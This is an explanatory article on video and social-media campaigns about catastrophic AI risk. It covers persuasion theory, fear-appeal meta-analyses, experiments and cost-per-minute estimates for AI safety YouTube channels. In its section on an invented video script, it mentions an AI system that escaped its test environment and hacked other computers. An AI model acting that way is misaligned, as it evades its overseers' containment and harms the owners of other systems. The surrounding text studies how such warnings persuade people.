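# Changing public beliefs about AI risk through video and social media

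## What AI risk videos try to change and how change is measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Since about 2025, nonprofits worried about this risk have paid for YouTube channels, sponsored videos, documentaries and advertising for people with no background in the subject. They hope that people who understand the danger will push governments to act. Finding out whether the videos change what viewers think or do is much harder than counting how many people watch them.

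### The claim

The argument in most of these videos has three steps. First, AI companies may succeed in building superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Second, such a system may not pursue what its makers intend, because engineers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data and then find out how they behave, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that says it pivoted from technical research to raising an alarm (MIRI, 2025), describes such systems as "grown, not crafted". Third, a system that is both more capable than people and at odds with them could cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop. Researchers use the word alignment for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

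Campaigners make claims of very different strengths about AI risk. Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video* follows a timeline from today's chatbots to systems far smarter than all of humanity combined, and concludes that such systems would pose a significant extinction risk. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* lists four ideas that Chana and Floyd wanted their first video to convey: superintelligence is plausible, it might come soon, it might determine much of how the coming decades go, and it is not on track to go well. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. A viewer could accept all four of Chana and Floyd's ideas and still reject Soares and Yudkowsky's claim.

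Experts disagree about whether AI threatens human extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for the idea that humanity is in imminent danger. According to the headline of *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the British campaign group ControlAI, "top experts" put the extinction risk on a par with nuclear war. Both statements can be true, since eminent people can hold a view that most of their colleagues reject, and a danger can be real without being imminent. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an open letter on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction but "deeply" disagrees with them. Because of this disagreement, a study that finds viewers more convinced after a video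 has measured persuasion, not whether they know more.

### From elites to the public

For years, people worried about AI risk mostly talked to insiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Advocates took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game".

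Part of the reason was distrust of mass communication. In a 2023 forum thread, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one organiser recalled that the field's thinkers had little faith in the wider information world and sometimes discouraged others from trying broad outreach. Another participant said this was because the field was tiny and, for fifteen years, the economy and health care had mattered far more to ordinary people. A third disagreed that the community had been unprepared and thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT launched.

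A few people had tried video early. Robert Miles, known from the computing channel Computerphile (University of Cambridge, *Engineering Safe AI* talk listing), started his own YouTube channel about AI safety in 2017. He said in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* that he aimed it "a bit more at the general public". Rational Animations followed. Its founder, who posts as Writer, wanted to spread ideas about clear reasoning and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), and its early animations covered Bitcoin and common errors of judgement. Even this made some supporters nervous, and one commenter quoted a warning from Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that broad outreach is "risky because it's hard to reverse". Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later recommended $1 million for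 the channel's videos on AI risk and related topics.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened the case for trying to change public opinion. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, that discussion of extinction risk had spread, and that public opinion would have to shift further before governments did enough. Working through insiders had also produced gains that were easy to undo. Transformer gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded.

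By 2025 and 2026 the effort had several centres:

- ControlAI pays creators (people or teams who publish regularly on YouTube, TikTok and similar platforms) to make videos about extinction risk. One such collaboration drew nearly 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026.
- 80,000 Hours runs AI in Context, a YouTube channel of long, cinematic documentaries with Aric Floyd as host.
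- The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, supports creators through the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* and paid for an $8 million advertising campaign, which Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, described at its launch.
- MIRI promotes Soares and Yudkowsky's book and helped to fund a month-long camp in Berkeley at which nearly 60 creators had to post a short video every day, as a reporter recounts in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*.
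- The Frame Fellowship gives experienced creators eight weeks of support, on condition that 60% of what they publish in that time concerns AI's effects on society.
- Drew Spartz makes narrative videos about AI disaster on his YouTube channel, Species.
- Hank Green, a science educator with a very large following, ran a ControlAI-sponsored episode of his show *SciShow*.
- *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat from superhuman AI, took the subject to film audiences.

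The researcher Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement on AI risk would end up relying on simplistic slogans and muddy the policy debate, Transformer reported. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, answered that technical people underestimate what the public can understand, though she found the fear of political polarisation more reasonable. Part of this disagreement is factual, and a good study could settle it. Evidence that a video made viewers angry without improving their understanding would give Leicht's argument some support.

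### Five things a video might change

The staff of AI in Context wrote in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two* that they track views and watch hours but have no good data on who watches or whether the videos change behaviour. A commenter from an animal charity asked what goal they were evaluating for, noting that awareness, public discussion and calls to elected representatives might each need a different video. The team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure.

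Five outcomes cover most of what campaigners want and researchers measure. The questions in the table are invented examples.

| Outcome | What it is | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What someone thinks is true or likely | "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that AI causes human extinction within 50 years?" |
| Concern | How much the prospect worries them | "How worried are you about advanced AI, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely)?" |
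| Salience | How much the issue is on their mind compared with other issues | "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" |
| Policy support | Whether they favour a particular measure | "Do you support or oppose a law against building superintelligence?" |
| Action | What they do | "Have you contacted a politician about AI in the past month?" |

These outcomes often diverge. Someone can believe in a risk and still feel fairly relaxed about the technology. Wilson, in a post urging more media outreach, quotes the research group Rethink Priorities' finding that US adults see a non-negligible chance of extinction from AI within 50 years but generally expect AI to do more good than harm. Policy support can also be much higher than salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that strong AI regulation is popular in surveys but that AI ranks low when people order it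 against other public issues, so a politician who reads only the first result will overestimate how many votes are at stake.

Campaign material can also be designed to change some outcomes and not others. In the Future of Life Institute advertisements that Combs describes, a narrator talks about children, teachers, first dates and the hands that built America, and one film closes with a call to regulate AI. A parent could come to favour regulation after watching it without changing their view of extinction. MIRI planned to show its *Do Not Accept* campaign in cinemas and on the streets of New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objected that the campaign's film stirs feelings about human extinction without linking extinction to superintelligence, so it persuades people only that extinction is bad, which they already thought. Another forum user, Caleb Biddulph, was less concerned about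 the missing link because he thought plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone.

People may act on AI risk without changing their minds about it. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, told Transformer that the task was less to convince people than to tell them they could make their representatives listen. ControlAI similarly offers viewers a tool for writing to lawmakers. More than 30,000 people had used its tools by January 2026, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), but that total does not show how many of them had changed their opinion. Green takes the warnings seriously enough to have made a sponsored episode about them, yet he still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

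### How researchers measure a change

The simplest design is a before-and-after study, in which researchers question the same people before and after they see a message, with no comparison group. MIRI's news update *Announcing: AI StopWatch* cites a survey of this type, which recorded views on AI risk before and after a talk by Soares in a Harvard book series. Such a survey is cheap and can show that views changed, but not what would have happened without the talk. The people who attend an author's talk are also not a representative sample of the public.

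A randomised experiment provides a comparison group. Researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, so on average the two groups differ only in whether they saw it. The difference between the groups' later answers estimates the message's effect.

In an invented example, researchers recruit 10,000 adults and ask whether the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Half say yes. The researchers then randomly assign 5,000 people to watch a ten-minute video about AI risk and the other 5,000 to watch a ten-minute video about coral reefs. A week later the researchers repeat the question, and 58% of the AI group say yes, compared with 55% of the coral group.

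The AI group rose from 50% to 58%, but the coral group also rose by 5 points, to 55%, perhaps because of AI news that week or because the first questionnaire set people thinking. The video's effect is therefore 58 − 55 = 3 percentage points. If the researchers had followed only the AI group, they would have reported the full 8-point rise. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A press release could make the same 3-point gap sound larger by calling it a relative increase of about 5.5%, since 3 is 5.5% of 55.

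With 5,000 people in each group, the 3-point result has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the true effect plausibly lies between 1 and 5 points. With 500 in each group, the margin would be about 6 points, and the researchers could not distinguish the same result from no effect.

For answers on a scale, researchers often report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Suppose average concern on the 0-to-10 scale is 5.5 in the AI group and 5.0 in the coral group, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The standardised effect is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group is more worried than about 58% of the coral group. With no effect, this would be 50%. Researchers can use the measure to compare studies that used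 different scales, but it doesn't show whether half a point of worry matters.

Randomisation does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that come from guessing what the researcher wants to hear. Someone who has just watched ten minutes on the dangers of AI can guess why the next question is about them. The coral group has no such hint, so part of the 3 points might come from viewers trying to please the researcher. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking later, in a survey that seems unrelated, or by recording behaviour instead of opinions.

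Online experiments are also artificial, because participants are paid to watch, whereas YouTube viewers can leave after eight seconds. A field experiment is a randomised experiment in ordinary life, for instance in people's own social media feeds. Its results are usually closer to what a campaign would achieve, and often smaller, because many people scroll past. If one in five people offered the video watches it, and it moves those viewers by 3 points, the average change across everyone offered it is 0.6 points.

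### Reach, effect and persistence

A campaign's total effect on any one outcome depends on three quantities:

total change = people reached × average change per person × share of the change that lasts

Researchers call the last term persistence. Suppose the invented video reaches a million different people, raises support for licensing by 3 percentage points, and 40% of that effect remains after three months. The video would then have produced 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 12,000 additional supporters at three months. If the effect vanished within a week, that number would be zero.

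The formula is easy to misuse. One fan can account for several views, so the view count can overstate how many people watched. An effect measured on people who watched the whole video does not apply to viewers who left during the introduction. Each outcome needs its own calculation, because concern might fade in days while a newly learned fact stays. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates is twice the true value, the result is eight times the true value.

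Some influence happens outside the product itself. Viewers talk to friends, journalists write about a theme, and a single lawmaker may matter more than thousands of other viewers. MIRI says members of Congress have told it that the book affected their thinking, which no survey of the general public would detect. The organisers of the Berkeley camp want friendly relationships with future celebrities they can call on later, whether or not those people ever post about AI.

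An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. A video that wins over 10 of every 100 viewers and drives away 7 produces the same average change, 3 points, as one that wins over 3 and drives away none. This difference matters especially to campaigners who fear that AI will become as partisan an issue as climate change.

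## How a message might change a belief

A video about AI risk may not change a viewer's mind because the viewer missed the point, distrusted the host, had heard it all before or decided that they could do nothing about the risk. Psychologists and political scientists have theories about each of these. Most of the evidence comes from messages about vaccines, smoking, cancer and other health topics, and only a handful of experiments have tested the theories on messages about AI.

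### Receiving and accepting

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. Rejecting a message takes some knowledge, because people have to notice that it clashes with something they already believe or value. People who follow public affairs closely therefore receive more messages but reject more of them. People who pay little attention miss most messages and accept many of the few they receive.

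In symbols:

chance of a changed view = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

The invented numbers below show why the audience matters.

| Viewer's interest in AI news | Receives the message in a feed | Accepts it once received | Changes view, in a feed | Changes view, if paid to watch closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 8% | 20% |
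| High | 80% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Moderately interested people change their beliefs most when a video appears in their social media feed, whereas the least interested change most in a study that pays everyone to watch. A campaigner who relies only on the study might therefore target people who would scroll past the video.

Surveys taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 fit the paid-to-watch pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of attendees with little prior familiarity raised their estimate of the risk afterward, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. Only 89 self-selected people answered both surveys, so these subgroups were small.

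Getting people to take in a message costs money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that traditional political campaigns spend about $100 for each voter they persuade, including the cost of getting voters' attention. The researchers avoided that cost in their own experiment by recruiting survey participants. A three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition rate for state residents raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points.

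Zaller also argued that most people answer a pollster's question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, rather than by reporting a fixed opinion. A video's points about AI are fresh right after someone watches it, so part of the effect measured then should fade as other considerations come to mind. The teacher's video moved support by 0.35 points on a five-point scale immediately and by 0.20 points five weeks later, so a little over half the effect lasted.

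### Arguments, surface cues and trust

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, concerns how hard people think about a message. Viewers who care about a subject and can follow it judge a message mainly by its arguments. Viewers who are bored or can't follow the subject rely on surface cues, such as a confident host, expensive animation or a long list of professors. Opinions that people have thought through should last longer and survive more criticism.

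The model implies that a weak step in an argument about AI risk reduces persuasion most among the most attentive viewers. A software engineer will probably notice a jump from "engineers cannot fully control these systems" to "everyone dies", while someone half-watching may not.

*Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues that pools many earlier experiments, includes some evidence on argument strength. In one of these experiments, by Meijnders and colleagues, a more frightening message did 0.47 standard deviations better than a milder one when its arguments were strong, but 0.27 worse when they were weak. In another by the same team, argument strength made no difference. Das and colleagues' experiments, with 23 to 52 people per comparison, produced effects from −1.09 to 2.12, too scattered to support any rule.

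The evidence on source credibility is only slightly more consistent. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada on the same list, using a credible source instead of one with low credibility raised the effect of a frightening message from −0.19 to 0.58 when the message didn't reassure people that they could protect themselves, and from 0.31 to 0.89 when it did. Umeh found a smaller gain, from 0.06 to 0.25. De Hoog and colleagues found that the less credible source did better, but they had only 30 people in each comparison.

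AI experts may not change their minds even when they rate an argument favourably. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which experts read short pieces on AI safety. They rated an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell most favourably, but the shifts in opinion after reading were too small to distinguish from chance. Experts know enough to resist an argument and may already have seen this one. The result also fits a warning from Chen and colleagues that how persuasive people rate a message is rarely related to how much it changes minds.

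It is also unclear who should deliver the message. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that American and Dutch participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. But the finding does not cover trust in a particular presenter, and someone who has watched the same science presenter for ten years may trust that person far more than YouTube channels in general.

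### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation means becoming absorbed in a story. An absorbed viewer pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and spends less effort thinking of objections. In theory, a film about one family during an AI disaster should therefore be more persuasive than a lecture on why the disaster might happen, especially for viewers who would argue with the lecture.

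Experiments on other distant risks suggest that how absorbed people are in a story may matter less than whether they feel it concerns them. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, they wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The other participants read a ready-made story on the same topic.

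Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the ready-made one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Writing also changed policy attitudes more, by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. In a correlational analysis, felt closeness accounted for most of the effect on attitudes that the researchers could explain, and absorption added nothing beyond its link with closeness. Effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic, as Zaller's model would suggest.

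A video cannot easily include details from each viewer's own life, such as their commute. Even personal stories can fail to change policy views. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 US parents either a factual climate report, a letter from a person in the future, or a letter supposedly from their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity.

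Researchers have tested how stories about AI affect people, though mostly not stories about extinction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a project led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia read about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every type of story increased concern, and stories about an individual victim increased it more than stories built on statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only hypothetical one. The write-up attributes the difference to vividness, although one of its figure captions reverses the vividness ratings. One commenter objected that raising concern is a good goal only if people also come to understand something true.

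### Fear and the ability to act

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. The most widely used theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It has the following steps:

1. The viewer judges the threat: how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention.
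2. If the threat seems serious, the viewer judges the recommended action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that they can carry it out.
3. If both beliefs are strong, the viewer tries to control the danger by taking the action.
4. If either is weak, the viewer tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or attacking the messenger.

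*Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that, as early as 1953, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described defensive reactions in which people stopped paying attention, became hostile to the communicator or minimised the threat.

Researchers still disagree about how effective fear appeals are. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) looked only at intentions and behaviour, and separated statements that an action works from statements that the audience can do it. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok) included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did.

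| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear overall | How efficacy changed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.43 with any efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.35 with a statement that the action works, 0.18 with no such information |
| *Threatening communication* | 6 studies | Depends on efficacy | 0.31 when efficacy was high, no effect when it was low |

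The figures are standardised effect sizes. The larger reviews suggest that fear helps somewhat even without efficacy information, while *Threatening communication* suggests that fear without it doesn't change behaviour at all. Its strict test is cleaner, because in the larger reviews messages with and without efficacy statements also differ in other ways, but six studies is a small number to generalise from.

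Some of Tannenbaum and colleagues' other results bear directly on video:

- More fear was not better. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (−0.05 across 21 samples).
- Messages recommending a single action, such as getting a vaccination, had twice the effect of those recommending a repeated one (0.43 against 0.21).
- Pictures and videos averaged 0.20 and text 0.36, but the margins of error overlap.
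- About 80% of the samples with a recorded delay measured the outcome on the same day, so the average reveals little about persistence.

They also found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfires, though individual messages can. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

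Another reason for caution is that a message may change attitudes without changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals had stronger effects on attitudes than on later steps such as the intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to tetanus vaccination.

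Climate change is probably a better comparison for AI than vaccination, because one person's choices cannot remove the danger. Frightening climate images draw people's attention to the issue but can make them feel less able to do anything about it. Bigsby and Albarracín put the average effect of fear at 0.06 for environmental and social topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for a group that includes vaccines and other diseases. But they had only 11 comparisons on the environment, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

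### What a viewer can do about AI

A frightened smoker can quit and get most of the benefit, but no one can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Viewers are usually asked to write to a lawmaker, which helps only if the lawmaker changes position, a law passes and the law reduces the danger. A viewer who gives each step a one-in-ten chance will give the letter a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping. Under Witte's model, a very frightening video that ends with this request may lead viewers to deny or avoid the danger, even if they found the argument sound. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* likewise argues that the prospect of everyone dying leaves people feeling powerless.

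Campaigners have mostly solved the easier half of the problem, which is making people feel able to act. ControlAI's tool makes writing to a lawmaker simple, which should raise self-efficacy, and sending a letter is a one-time action. But in Bigsby and Albarracín's data, messages did better when they said the action works, not when they told people they could do it (0.29 with that reassurance, 0.31 without). If that carries over to AI, a video should spend its last twenty seconds on a case where letters changed a lawmaker's position, rather than on how quickly viewers can send one. The evidence is thin, because only one study in their collection varied the two kinds of reassurance separately.

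It is also harder to claim honestly that an action will reduce the danger from AI than that a vaccine will prevent tetanus. A campaigner can truthfully say that lawmakers read letters, but not that a licensing law would prevent a catastrophe. Whether campaigners should frighten people at all is a separate, moral question.

The closest test of the theory on AI risk is Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (x-risk is short for existential risk). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, one highlighted efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

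The fearful article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction risk the top rating of 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

Support for a federal AI regulator followed a different pattern. All three articles increased it, and the hopeful one had the highest average, though the differences between them were not statistically significant. Fear was still associated with more support, but so was the belief that regulation would work, which was stronger after the hopeful article. This is roughly what Witte's model predicts, but it is not a clean test because Roniger did not vary fear and efficacy independently. She used only one article for each emotion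 and acknowledges that the articles differed in more than emotion. She also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Political views can also keep people who see AI as dangerous from supporting action on it. Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Zaller's model explains this, since a person can accept a warning but reject a remedy that conflicts with their view of government.

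### One-sided messages, two-sided messages and inoculation

A one-sided message contains only arguments for its conclusion. A two-sided message also includes opposing views, which it may or may not answer. In theory, an attentive viewer will think of the main objections anyway, so answering them removes a reason to disagree and makes the speaker look fair. Stating an objection without answering it creates doubts in people who had none.

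A common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the surge of interest and investment in AI. It concedes that very abstract talk about future systems could distract people if it explicitly played down current harms. A video could also cite research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which, according to the University of Zurich's summary, shows that people remain aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The video could therefore reply that the two concerns can coexist, but it should not belittle present harms.

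Inoculation works on a similar principle but aims to protect a belief from later attack. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. The speaker warns people that someone will try to change their minds, then gives them a weakened version of the argument and a reply to it. When they meet the full argument, they recognise it and have an answer ready. A video might warn that AI companies will say regulation means losing to China, then explain what is wrong with that argument. Researchers have tried inoculation in YouTube advertising, though not about AI risk.

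Opponents can use the same method against AI risk videos, and even a simple warning may reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers randomly warned some participants before a chatbot tried to change their views. The warning helped protect them against persuasion. In an older experiment, also from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list, Fukada gave female participants different combinations of warnings before a frightening message. The message's effect averaged 0.72 in the groups that knew it was meant to persuade them and 0.93 in the others, so it remained large either way.

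### One script, conflicting advice

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends moving from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to an AI system that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then to future catastrophe. An invented script loosely on that pattern might run:

1. "Leah is a nurse. Last year her hospital replaced half the night staff with software."
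2. "This summer, an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked other computers."
3. "Companies want to build systems smarter than any person, and they can't reliably control what those systems will try to do."
4. "If they succeed, everyone could die."
5. "Some experts think that's far-fetched. Here is their best argument, and here is our reply."
6. "Write to your representative. It takes two minutes."

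Zaller's model supports opening with something that makes people stop scrolling, and line 4 would do that better than Leah. But if line 4 comes first, it frightens people long before they hear what they can do. It may also make the video less credible, as happened with Roniger's fearful article. Moderate fear seems to work as well as extreme fear in health messages, so a campaigner could soften line 4 without losing much, unless the aim is to convince people that extinction is possible.

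Leah's story should reduce objections while viewers are absorbed in it, but line 5 interrupts by asking them to start thinking of objections. The elaboration likelihood model supports this interruption, because it predicts that people who have weighed the argument will keep their new opinion longer. Line 5 mostly adds length and doubt for viewers who have never heard the objections and won't hear them later, but leaving it out could make the whole video look like propaganda to someone who follows AI news. Leah's story may also leave viewers worried about hospital jobs and no more convinced of line 4.

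Line 6 emphasises how easy the action is, whereas the fear research supports giving evidence that it works. A credible example of a successful letter would help, but it would leave less time to explain line 3, and a viewer who does not understand line 3 may have little idea what to ask for.

Some of this advice has a test on AI risk behind it, while the rest is borrowed:

| Prediction | Evidence on AI risk | Borrowed evidence |
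|---|---|---|
| Newcomers change their views more than experts | Harvard survey, without a comparison group | Experiments on science funding and satellites |
| Attentive viewers respond more to argument quality | No direct test in these studies | A few small fear experiments, with mixed results |
| Individual victims raise concern more than statistics | Ward's experiment, mostly not on extinction | Research on sympathy and helping |
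| Absorbing stories change policy views | No direct test in these studies | Mixed: personal stories sometimes did, climate letters did not |
| Fear raises perceived risk | Roniger's experiment | Not needed |
| Fear works better when the remedy seems effective | Suggestive results from Roniger | Three meta-analyses, mainly on health |
| Answering objections makes a change last | No direct test in these studies | General persuasion theory |

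A simple experiment could settle the conflict over line 6. Researchers could make two versions of a video, one ending with "it takes two minutes" and the other with "here is a law that letters helped to pass", assign viewers to them at random, and count how many in each group send a letter.

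## Views, watch time, costs and letters to lawmakers

Groups that make AI risk videos know a good deal about their audiences without running experiments. YouTube gives every channel its view counts and watch time, creators know roughly what they spent, and ControlAI counts the messages people send through its letter-writing tool. These records show how often people watched and sometimes what they did next, but almost nothing about whether anyone changed their mind.

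### The price of a minute of attention

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared about ten channels and podcasts by how much valuable watch time each produced per dollar. They presented the post as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a reference to the charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good a donation does. Chen had a stake in the subject because his funding platform, Manifund, had paid for AI safety videos and, as he told its newsletter readers, might pay for more.

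Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost gives a channel's score. The three Q terms are judgements:

- **Qa, quality of audience.** A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Abramovitch expected most audiences to fall between 1 and 10, but suggested a value as high as a billion for an audience of just the US president.
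- **Qf, fidelity of message.** This is how well a video conveys something important, compared with the average Robert Miles video. If an evaluator would trade five minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.2.
- **Qm, alignment of message.** This has nothing to do with aligning AI systems. It runs from 1, for exactly the message the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to −1 for the opposite. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a pause video 0.5.

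Abramovitch chose the weights himself, after watching a lot of the videos and talking to Chen and others. He invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

The rest of the formula also involves choices, though it looks more objective. When creators didn't send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. He counted unpaid work as a cost and subtracted each channel's revenue from its costs. For Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, he put costs at $750,000 and revenue at $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. Without that subtraction, the podcast's score would fall by two thirds.

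He estimated that good AI safety channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Cognitive Revolution and Drew Spartz's channel, Species, did best, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations came eighth. It had the most views but had also spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

Abramovitch compared these scores with simpler ways of buying attention. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after tripling to account for its mostly American audience. These figures leave out production costs. On the other hand, the wage and YouTube figures have no quality weights, which makes the channels look better than they should by comparison. Before weighting, Miles's channel provides about 32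 minutes per dollar, three or four times the wage and YouTube figures. After weighting, its score is about 379, or 38 to 47 times those figures.

### One channel, worked through

Abramovitch estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching Miles's videos. He had found about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years, and from this he guessed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. The calculation then runs as follows:

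1. 31.6 million minutes ÷ $1 million = 31.6 minutes per dollar.
2. The audience weight is 12. Fidelity is 1, because Miles's videos are the reference, and the message weight is also 1, so the combined weight is 12 × 1 × 1 = 12.
3. 31.6 × 12 = about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Rational Animations' audience had a weight of only 4. If Miles's audience had the same weight, his score would drop to 126, below the range Abramovitch gave for good channels.

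Miles replied that his channel's true total was about 46.4 million minutes, and that his appearances on the much larger channel Computerphile had added an estimated 97.3 million more. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in total. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include what Miles could have earned doing something else.

| Version of Miles's row | Viewer minutes | Cost | Combined weight | Score per dollar |
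|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Same, with Rational Animations' audience weight | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| Miles's own data for his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Adding his Computerphile videos | 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Same, counting only his grants as costs | 143.7 million | $0.3 million | 12 | 5,747 |

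The highest score is about 45 times the lowest, and a reasonable person could defend any of the last four rows. The Computerphile rows are probably too favorable, since the channel already had an audience and presumably had its own costs.

### Whose minutes count

The weight of 12 came partly from an informal survey. Over three days, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. He messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety and met the rest at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

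Michaël Trazzi, the hunger striker, also interviews researchers on YouTube and posts clips about AI on TikTok. He objected that Miles had been almost the only person making this kind of video for about eight years, so people in the field would naturally think of him first. Abramovitch accepted that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. But he pointed out that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile and are young people who enjoy hard technical problems, the group AI safety organisations most want to recruit. He added that the trading firm Jane Street pays millions to advertise on channels with similar audiences and fairly modest view counts.

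The point about Computerphile is more convincing than the survey. People who already socialise in AI safety circles can say how they got there, but Abramovitch didn't hear from the viewers who watched Miles and did nothing. He could have got the same answers whether Miles had recruited one viewer in a thousand or one in a million.

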